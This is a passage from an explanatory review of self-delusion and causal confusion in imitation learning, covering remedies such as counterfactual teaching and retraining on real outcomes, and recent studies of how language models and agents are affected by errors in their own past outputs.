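The hidden cause also has to last long enough for the model to learn about it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes the cause stays the same within each trajectory. Swamy and colleagues point out that a longer history does not help if the cause changes at every step and affects only one observation each time.

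Even when the method works, the model imitates the expert, including the expert's faults. In the five-armed game, a model that has identified the best arm will still pull one of the others 40% of the time.

### Guesses that become facts

For a language model, the hidden cause is whatever the writers of the training text knew, intended or felt but did not write down. Suppose a user writes the first word of a text, the model writes the second, and the user writes the third. Ortega and colleagues show that a model predicting the fourth word should use the first and third words as evidence about what the user knows, and its own word only to interpret the user's reply. If it conditions on all three, it treats the second word as evidence too, as if an informed writer had chosen it, which is the same mistake as in the bandit.

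In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. It doesn't know, so it guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements have usually seen the paper, so the model continues as if the guess were correct.

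Suppose the model considers ten names equally likely to be a paper's author, and people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. The model picks Maxwell at random, so the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper is still 10%. If the model treats its own statement as a person's, its estimate rises to 95%. It might then describe Maxwell's other work or explain how the paper fits into Maxwell's career.

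Douglas and colleagues stress that neither a larger model nor more data would solve this problem. Esanu notes in *Scrutinizing the foundations* that writers usually equate self-delusion with exposure bias. But "The author is Maxwell" could easily appear in human text, and the mistake is assuming that someone informed wrote it.

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an invented conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer replies that it's tacos, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the assistant treating its own sentences as evidence.

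That explains how a guess about cheeseburgers could become a firm belief. It doesn't fully explain why the assistant returns to that belief after the customer has corrected it and the assistant itself has said that tacos are on the menu. A model that conditioned on the whole conversation should have moved toward tacos. The Maxwell example is a clearer case of self-delusion.

Real chat models may also be able to distinguish some of their own words from words someone else inserted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers insert an out-of-place answer into a Claude model's response, the model by default says the answer was an accident. This suggests that the model may not treat every token in its context alike, though it doesn't mean that the model discounts its own guesses.

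### Misjudging its own future actions

A model can also go wrong by treating its own action as evidence about what it will do later. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game in which a player chooses between diamonds and hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

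Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and its builders then ask it for moves that lead to a win. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because the next two choices must also be diamonds, while one who starts with a heart wins half the time. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if the model started with a diamond, it would go on to choose two more and win. It wrongly bases its first move on how random players would continue, rather than on how it would continue itself.

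Asking a model for a win can also cause self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on a desired result gives the model false evidence about hidden causes. In a card game with a random deal, for instance, most recorded wins might come from players with good hands. A model asked to continue a record marked as a win may then play as if it had a good hand.

### When an action is good evidence

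Self-delusion fades when other observations reveal the hidden cause. In the Maxwell example, a title page in the prompt would do this. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter most when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. Their argument doesn't show how often language models are in that position.

Sometimes an action determines the hidden fact. Suppose the host of the two-box game waits for the player to choose and then secretly puts the prize in that box. The choice now causes the prize's location, so opening box 1 guarantees that the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning and intervening give the same answer in this case, and the model is correct to assign all its probability to the chosen box.

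If a model writing a story names a ship's captain Maxwell, that is the captain's name, and the rest of the story should use it. But if the model guesses an author's name in a bibliography, having written the name is not evidence that it's correct. A model that never drew conclusions from its own words would avoid self-delusion, but it couldn't keep a plot consistent.

To choose the right rule, the model therefore needs information about which variables cause which. Ortega and Braun show that two causal graphs can give the same probabilities for everything in the records but imply different effects for an intervention, so the records alone may not be enough to tell the graphs apart.

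The argument also assumes that the model has already used everything in its history when it acts, so its choice adds only randomness. This is true of an ideal Bayesian predictor, but a real network can do only limited computation per token. An intermediate result that it works out and writes down can be useful evidence later, because the network might not be able to recompute it in a single step. But the model can mislead itself if it treats a guess as a calculated result.

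### Causal confusion and copycat policies

Causal confusion, rather than self-delusion, may explain why a driving policy keeps braking just because it has been braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One sees only the road, and the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

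Because a driver usually brakes for many video frames in a row, the brake light is an excellent predictor of braking. The first network learns to brake only when the light is on, so it never starts to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has to rely on the pedestrian, and it drives well. The first network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, an error called causal confusion.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either failed completely or needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert better but played worse.

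Repeating the previous action is an especially common form of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. In a recording of this drive, a policy that always copies the last action predicts every moment correctly except the one when the car starts to move, but on the road it would never start. The paper argues that such "copycat" policies arise when an expert's actions change slowly and a learner can infer the last action from its observations, for example by comparing two camera frames.

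Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six simulated movement tasks, using clones that saw the two most recent observations. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, it predicted the clones' actions more accurately than the expert's. In the humanoid task, its error on the expert was about 38 times its error on the clone. The more a clone's predictability exceeded the expert's, the less reward the clone tended to earn. Some clones controlling a simulated cheetah never started running.

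Training a model to predict the expert more accurately can reduce causal confusion but not self-delusion. In the dashboard example, a policy that responds to pedestrians predicts the expert at least as well as one that responds to the dashboard light, because it also predicts when braking starts. More varied demonstrations could therefore favor the better policy. In the bandit example, the policy that plays better predicts the expert less well, because it doesn't use the information in the expert's pulls. Training that rewards only accurate prediction will therefore favor the deluded policy.

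Covering the dashboard hides the misleading input and improves the car's driving. Hiding the model's own pulls in the bandit would also remove the false evidence, but it would make the wins and losses useless, because the model could no longer match them to the arms that produced them.

Both errors can contribute to the same failure. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which a network learned to drive in a realistic video game. When the network was also given the car's past positions, it predicted the demonstrations better but covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely. The past positions may have led the network to copy its last action even when the camera showed what to do. They may also have given it evidence of something the human driver knew but the camera didn't show. The results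 don't show which problem mattered more.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. Swamy and colleagues say that de Haan and colleagues studied a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use, rather than missing information. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) also attributes the repeated braking of self-driving cars to this mismatch and argues that other researchers have mistaken it for a causal problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both errors in one framework, in which a hazard on the road is a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light.

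*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework but notes that research on causal confusion usually assumes that the learner's observations reveal the hazard. If the camera shows the pedestrian, the network has the information it needs but has learned to use the wrong part. Even a perfect predictor can mistake its own braking for a sign that someone is there if a parked van hides the pedestrian from the camera but not from the human driver.

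## What removes the self-delusion?

Some imitators have no delusion to remove. Conditioning and intervening differ only in the factor P(a | θ, h), the probability that the expert takes action a given the hidden cause θ and the history h. If the expert knew nothing about θ beyond what the history shows, the expert's choice depended on h alone, and this factor is the same for every θ. Conditioning on an action and its result o then gives

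P(θ | h, a, o) ∝ P(θ | h) × P(a | h) × P(o | θ, h, a).

The middle factor no longer contains θ, so it cancels when the values are rescaled to add up to 1, leaving the intervening rule.

Suppose the people who demonstrated the five-armed slot machine didn't know which arm was best, and all used the same rule for learning from wins and losses. Someone who pulled arm 3 again after losing on it had no private information about that arm. A model trained on these records could treat its own pulls as evidence without harm, because a pull gives no information about the arms beyond the earlier wins and losses.

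Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, point out that popular imitation methods assume the learner sees everything the expert used. They prove that if it does, and no other hidden factor influences the expert's action, copying the expert's action probabilities also reproduces the expert's results.

### Asking the expert what it would have done

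When the expert does know more, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a hidden cause at random, such as which arm is best. Tell the expert but not the learner.
2. Have the learner assign probabilities to the expert's next action, then pick its own action at random according to those probabilities.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in this situation. The loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to this answer.
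4. Discard the expert's answer and let the environment respond to the learner's action. Only that action and the response enter the history.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the task ends.

The learner also trains on the environment's responses in the ordinary way, by predicting each one before it arrives.

To see why this works, suppose the learner pulled arm 3 first and lost in 1,300 training games. The learner didn't know the best arm, so only the loss is evidence about which arm is best, and arm 3 is best in 100 of these games. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so it would answer "arm 3" in 60 of those 100 games and in 120 of the other 1,200. The learner therefore learns to pull arm 3 again with probability 180/1,300, or about 14%, as the intervening rule gives. In the expert's own records, arm 3 is best in a third of the games that start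 with a loss on it, so a clone learns to pull it again with probability 27%.

The network needs no explicit rule about interventions, because its own actions during training don't depend on the hidden cause. Their probabilities therefore cancel, as P(a | h) does above.

In a conversation, the network also has to distinguish the user's words from its own, because only the user's words are evidence about what the user knows. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token and its intervened version (the same token written by the model) as two different symbols. If the original alphabet has two symbols, a history of three tokens could then take 64 forms instead of eight. Training has to cover both versions of every token because nobody knows in advance which party will write which part.

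### The same procedure as DAgger, for another reason

In DAgger, too, the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues designed it for learners that make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. As Ortega and colleagues note, a learner that could predict the expert's probabilities exactly would gain little from DAgger. But if there is a hidden cause, even a learner that fits the expert's records exactly ends up with the deluded policy, so it needs the expert's labels.

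DAgger can therefore also remove self-delusion, provided the expert knows the hidden cause when giving labels and the learner can see its own history. Swamy and colleagues observe that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to forward training, an older method that trains a separate policy for each step. DAgger differs slightly because it usually starts with a round in which the expert chooses every action, and it keeps the data from that round. Those data are misleading because the past actions in them are evidence about the hidden cause, but they become a smaller share of the dataset as the learner adds its own rounds.

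### Why recordings can't answer the question

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is present during training. Ortega and colleagues argue that recordings can't, in general, replace the expert. Suppose a recording of the two-box game shows the expert opening box 2, but the learner picks box 1. The recording doesn't show the result of that choice. The trainer could switch to a recording that starts with box 1, but the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The learner would then find a prize every time, so it would keep the delusion it started with.

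Collecting more recordings doesn't help, even if they include every possible sequence. The expert in the slot-machine game sometimes pulls a wrong arm, so a large enough dataset contains every sequence of pulls and wins. But arm 3 is the best arm in 20% of all games and in 60% of the recordings that begin with a pull of arm 3. A trainer who switches to one of those recordings has probably changed the best arm too, and more recordings would not change the 60%. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings requires assumptions about the hidden cause. In 2021, they considered building these assumptions into training an open problem.

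### Assuming a causal diagram

One possible assumption is a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which but not how strongly. Zhang and colleagues show when a learner can use the diagram and the recordings to match the expert's results on a single decision, even if the recordings don't show the reward. Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, is to delete the arrows that leave the action and check whether some set of observed variables blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward. If such a set exists, the learner should copy the expert's action probabilities given those variables and ignore all other inputs. Otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

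In one example, a drone films a highway from above, recording the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver also watches. If the light affects both the driver's action and the reward, no set of observed variables passes the test. In a small numerical version, the driver always succeeds and a perfect clone succeeds half the time.

A second version shows how an extra input can do harm. The tail light doesn't affect the reward directly, but the footage also shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car's braking depends on both the tail light and the weather, and the weather affects the reward. A clone that uses the braking as a clue to the tail light makes its speed depend on the weather, although the expert's speed does not. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's reward distribution and the expert's. It was 0.29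 for the clone that used every input and 0.002 for one that ignored the car on the left.

The two-box game fails the test, because the prize's location affects both the expert's choice and the result, and the learner sees nothing beforehand that would reveal it. This is the correct answer, since no learner could match the expert there. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of actions, where the learner's own past actions may or may not be safe to use as inputs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* also allows for noise that is hidden from the expert. It uses the earlier part of each trajectory as an "instrument", a source of variation that the current noise can't have caused.

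Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent compounding errors. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes simulations of walking robots in mazes. In one task, the expert knew which way the robot was facing, while the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. When the wind changed after training, ordinary clones that used the compass never reached the goal. Clones that ignored it achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze (about 300 steps per successful run), but 71% in a large one (about 700 steps). With a more complex humanoid body, a different disturbance and runs of over 1,000 steps, they achieved 31%. The tasks differed in more than length, but in the large maze the robot followed the expert's path at first and then drifted away from it.

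Tagor and colleagues developed two methods that also ignore the compass but let the robot practice, and both did better than the clones in these two compass mazes. In each maze, one of the two slightly exceeded the expert's success rate. An older method that also combined practice with ignoring the compass did worse than the clones. In the large maze it rarely reached the goal, so it had few complete runs to learn from. Tagor and colleagues also found that using the compass did no harm under the original winds, so testing under those winds would not have exposed the problem. All their causal methods need the correct diagram, which an engineer can write down for a simulator but would struggle to produce for the people who write web text.

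### Letting the learner catch up

Zhang and colleagues require the learner to match the expert's results from the start. Swamy and colleagues allow it to begin badly and ask whether it eventually does as well as the expert on average. They make these main assumptions:

- A long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about the hidden cause. In most of their examples the cause stays fixed throughout the task.
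- Early mistakes are recoverable, so u, the most that one wrong action can cost, stays limited.
- Some policy the learner can represent approaches the expert's behavior as the history grows.

Under these assumptions, a learner that trains on its own runs can eventually match the expert. If its error rate in those runs settles at ε, it falls short of the expert by at most about uε per step, and early mistakes stop mattering. A learner trained only on the expert's runs has a weaker bound, which adds up the errors from every step. Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in some problems, so an early mistake may hurt the learner for the rest of the task.

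The theory also covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner doesn't need to question an expert. It tries actions in the environment and adjusts its behavior until no scoring rule from a given class distinguishes its results from the expert's.

Swamy and colleagues tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed. The expert knew the speed from the start. In one task the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and in the other it found out the speed after 200 steps. Giving the clones the last five steps of history made them worse on average, while DAgger did not get sharply worse. Self-delusion would produce this result, but it may not be the cause. When another team repeated the experiment with one of the robots and unlimited demonstrations, cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the original clones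 had too little data, in which case the failure was an ordinary mismatch between training and use.

### Inferring the hidden cause from the world's responses

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues also showed, in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, that recordings alone can sometimes be enough. They assume infinitely many recordings of infinite length, a hidden cause that stays fixed within each recording, and an expert who takes every action in every situation infinitely often.

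Each recording then reveals its own hidden cause. In the slot-machine game, a very long recording shows how often each arm pays and which arm the expert prefers. When the learner plays, it gives more weight to recordings whose payout rates fit its own wins and losses. The weights don't depend on how likely the expert would have been to pull the same arms. The learner then imitates the weighted average of the experts, which Vuorio and colleagues prove is exactly the intervening policy.

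This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' argument, which allows for added assumptions. Recordings of the two-box game break those assumptions because each contains only one action and never shows the inside of the other box. An expert who always pulled the best arm would also break them, because the recordings would contain no information about the other arms. A very reliable expert is therefore both the least useful for this method and the most likely to cause delusion.

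For practical use, Vuorio and colleagues replace the infinite recordings with practice in the environment:

1. The learner acts without knowing the hidden cause, and one network learns to infer the cause from how the environment responds.
2. This network estimates the hidden cause behind each of the expert's recordings.
3. A second network learns to predict the expert's actions from the situation and the estimated cause.
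4. In use, the learner updates its estimate after every response and acts as the expert would if the estimate were correct.

The learner's practice actions don't depend on the true cause, so the first network can't learn to treat actions as evidence of that cause. The expert doesn't have to answer questions.

In the slot-machine game, a network trained by cloning the expert closely matched the conditioning rule, even though it received fresh demonstrations for every update. This supports the claim that a lack of data doesn't cause self-delusion. The network trained with the new method matched the intervening rule.

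Vuorio and colleagues then tried three control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped. In the others, a simulated cheetah had to run at an unknown speed and a four-legged robot had to find an unknown goal. Cloning did much worse than an imitator that knew the hidden cause, while DAgger came close to that imitator in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in two tasks and came close with the four-legged robot, which sometimes set off in the wrong direction and had no expert to show it how to recover. Because the team added noise to make the environment's responses weak evidence compared with the expert's actions, the results show how serious the problem can be but not how common it is.

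GAIL, a popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, did better than cloning on the lander but worse on the other two tasks. It also failed on the slot machine, where the expert chooses partly at random, because GAIL's scoring rule always gives some fixed choice the highest score. So the guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove for such methods may be hard to achieve in practice.

### Retraining on real outcomes

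Douglas and colleagues need neither an expert to question nor an explicit estimate of the hidden cause. They let the model act, record what happens, and retrain it on the results. A model trained on the expert's records predicts the outcome o of an action as

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a),

where the sum runs over the values of θ. When the model acts, its choice doesn't depend on θ, so P(a | θ) equals P(a) and the last fraction is 1. The new records therefore have the correct frequencies, and a model that fits them learns the correct prediction. In the two-box game, half the boxes it opens contain frogs, and after retraining it expects a prize half the time. Whoever runs the game doesn't have to tell the model where the prize was, but does have to place it independently of the model's choice.

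A model can predict correctly and still choose badly. A player stuck on arm 3 would learn from its own records that arm 3 usually loses, but also that the player will probably pull arm 3 again. Douglas and colleagues therefore mark each record with its final result and ask the model to continue a record marked as a success.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five have a new random setting each time. The recorded players know the whole code. A small transformer trained on their games confidently predicts that the lock will open once it has flipped the last switches, because the lock always opened for those players. The researchers measured the gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities on a scale where certainty about a one-in-four event scores 1.39. The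 gap was 1.39 before the model trained on its own attempts, including the failures, and 0.18 afterwards.

The model's success rate barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time, so the expert's games were still useful. The model learned the fixed part of the code from those games and learned from its own attempts to be uncertain about the rest.

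### Three cards

Retraining also reduces predictor-policy incoherence, the other failure that Douglas and colleagues describe. A model with this failure chooses its next move as if its later moves would be as poor as those in the training data. In their three-card game, playing three diamonds always wins, and opening with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and asked for a win opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win from there. Once its own games are in the data, every game that opens with a diamond is a win.

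Suppose the model opens with a diamond with probability p. A fraction p of its games are then wins with diamonds, and (1 − p)/2 are wins that began with a heart. A model retrained on the winning games opens with a diamond with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond:

| | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
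| Model trained on their games and asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any task that has finitely many situations, actions and steps and gives a single win-or-lose reward at the end. The original policy must give every action some probability in every situation, because retraining can't favor an action the model never takes. The proof also assumes that the model sees the full situation and fits the data exactly.

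They tested the idea on tic-tac-toe with a model based on the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from the history and the desired result. They first trained the model on all 255,168 possible games. Then they set a win as the desired result, had it play against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a draw counted as half a win, the model's average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and to 0.83 after the second. When it went second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there.

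The measured incoherence, which compares the model's moves when it is asked to win with its moves when it isn't, didn't fall steadily. In games where the model went first, it was 4.5 before retraining, 4.0 after one round and 4.6 after two. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a decline only in the long run. But the experiment gives better evidence that retraining improves play than that the improvement comes from removing incoherence.

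### When retraining confirms the delusion

Ortega and colleagues warn of the opposite effect. They argue that if a language model's text joins the data from which models learn, retraining will only confirm its delusions. This is compatible with the results of Douglas and colleagues because the two groups have different data in mind. The effect of retraining depends on whether the data include the world's real response to what the model did.

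Suppose a model writes the whole record of a two-box game. It writes that it opened box 1 and, because it assigns a prize a probability of 1, that it found one. A thousand such records contain a thousand prizes, so a model retrained on them still assigns a prize a probability of 1. If someone instead opens a real box after each choice and writes down what is inside, about 500 of the thousand records contain frogs.

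Suppose a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and goes on to describe Maxwell's career. Adding this text to the training data makes the guess look like knowledge. But if there are ten equally likely authors and someone checks each guess against the title page, about nine in ten texts will contain a correction. A model trained on those texts can learn how unreliable its guesses are.

Real responses can still mislead if someone who knows the hidden cause influences the model's recorded actions. For example, a car might learn from its own drives while a safety driver brakes whenever the radio warns of a closed lane. If the records don't show who braked, braking is again evidence of a warning, and the retrained car may again brake for no reason and then change lanes. Marking each action with who chose it would let the model learn that only the driver's braking is a sign of a closed lane.

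## Do current language models and agents go wrong because of their own past outputs?

Language models that don't reason before answering make more mistakes when the conversation already contains mistakes attributed to them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edit the record of a model's past behavior and then let the model continue. These experiments show that the record affects what the model does next, but it is less clear why, and in particular whether self-delusion occurs in real models.

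### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

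Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, though even a constant error rate could have produced the result above. The team counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect. But accuracy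 at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to get the task right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each new turn more independently. The team read samples of the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

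Simpler remedies worked less well. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Asking models to check the previous total before each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped a lot. This is possible here because the task needs only the last total, but many real tasks depend on much earlier turns.

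Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in records of failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general-assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more than 3,100 agent runs and treated accumulated errors as a separate category. They found that failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks got longer.

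### Carrying an old mistake forward

A model can carry an earlier mistake forward without making a new one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) showed this with a simulated ledger. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received a record at each step and had to reply with several items, including a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps.

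Serval then altered one past reply, shortly after step 100, so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still 10 too high. When each new message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Under the running-sum study's scoring rule, the runs without reminders contain no new errors, because the model kept adding 1 correctly after the false entry. Building on the last number was also sensible, since the instructions asked for a continuing count. The result therefore shows that the model depends on its history, which is a weaker finding than self-conditioning.

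Irrelevant text did more damage than the planted number. A block of it before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs. Serval repeated this over 200 steps and found errors in 15 of 20 runs. Errors occurred in 19 runs when meaningless filler followed the block, and in none when a correct reminder of the same length followed it instead. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct count, and four returned to it for at least five steps but later lost it. So irrelevant text can cause the first error, and the model's own history can then preserve it.

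### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

Muru Zhang and colleagues described a related pattern in 2023 as hallucination snowballing: once a language model has made something up, its next words tend to agree with it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models continue this way because they don't know better. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model carry on. Some errors were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and others were flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it. Tsui measures this gap as

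blind spot = 1 − (success rate after an error in its own reply) / (success rate after the same error in the user's message),

where success means reaching the right final answer. A model that succeeds 80% of the time after the user's errors and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 openly available models without reasoning was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

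Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. This may work because "Wait" usually comes just before a correction in ordinary text, so a model that predicts likely text will write one.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in sets of example answers used for fine-tuning. The typical answer in the usual sets contained none, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170. Further training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76%. ALVINN's training data similarly lacked examples of recovering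 from mistakes. Better examples helped in both cases, so the blind spot looks more like a gap in the demonstrations than like self-delusion.

The planted errors probably exaggerate how often this matters. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he moved these into the user's message, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may come from problems that the models couldn't solve at all. Tsui also acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn, because only an error in the user's message is followed by a fresh reply.

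Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect when they took a wrong claim from a model's private reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from another source, such as a user or a memory store. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

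### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent acts by writing calls, which are short commands for other software to carry out. When a call fails, the usual practice is to add both the call and the error message to the transcript and let the model try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this makes them more likely to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the failure was added to the transcript. The share of cases in which the model would write the failed call word for word, if it always took the most likely next token, rose from 0% to 19%.

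The models had not chosen the failed calls. Gumaan made them by damaging correct ones, for instance by leaving out a required detail, so that every model faced the same mistakes. He then separated the effect of the call from that of the error message by replacing the message with a neutral acknowledgement:

total change = change with a neutral reply + further change when the reply reports failure.

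Each term is a change in the natural logarithm of the failed call's probability. For the largest model, the terms were 11.67 and 2.24, totaling 13.91. Across the models, the call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, on repairing computer programs, the error message lowered the probability slightly, but far less than the program's presence in the transcript raised it.

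Telling the models not to repeat a failed call had no useful effect. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as in the standard transcript, because it put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake. Within each model family, the larger model was less affected. Gumaan's data don't show whether the effect persists in the far larger models that most working agents use.

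### A clean history and an uncorrected mistake

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) tested much larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The team saved 319 runs at a point where an agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the history in several ways, left the grid unchanged, and let the two models continue. They measured recovery, the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that held the right value at the end.

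| History the model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the wrong entry visible | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note that names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but the rewritten one did harm while the other helped. The rewritten history marked a square as finished when the grid still held the wrong value, so a model had little reason to return to that square. This explains only part of the 6.4-point loss, since 4.1 points came from other squares, and the team has no explanation for those.

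This is not self-delusion, in which a model draws a false conclusion from a true record. A record of the agent's own action did mislead the model, but the rewritten history included a false confirmation from the grid software, and a careful human reader would have believed it too. All 319 histories also came from models other than the two that continued them. The truthful note and the rewritten entry differed in apparent author and position as well as in truth, so the comparison can't show whether a model relies more on its own entries than on a user's note.

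Pakhomov and colleagues ran a second experiment in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, and varied whether the change was actually there and whether the software's message reported success. A success message lowered the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. The models generally acted on the message, which helped when it was true.

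### How often agents recover unaided

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 complete agent runs to measure how often agents correct their own mistakes in ordinary use, which the experiments above do not show. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop and browser tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, typically within three. The web records contained no screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries from the researchers.

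Some models recovered from their errors much more often than others. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. LeCun's argument that long outputs are bound to go wrong assumes that models never recover.

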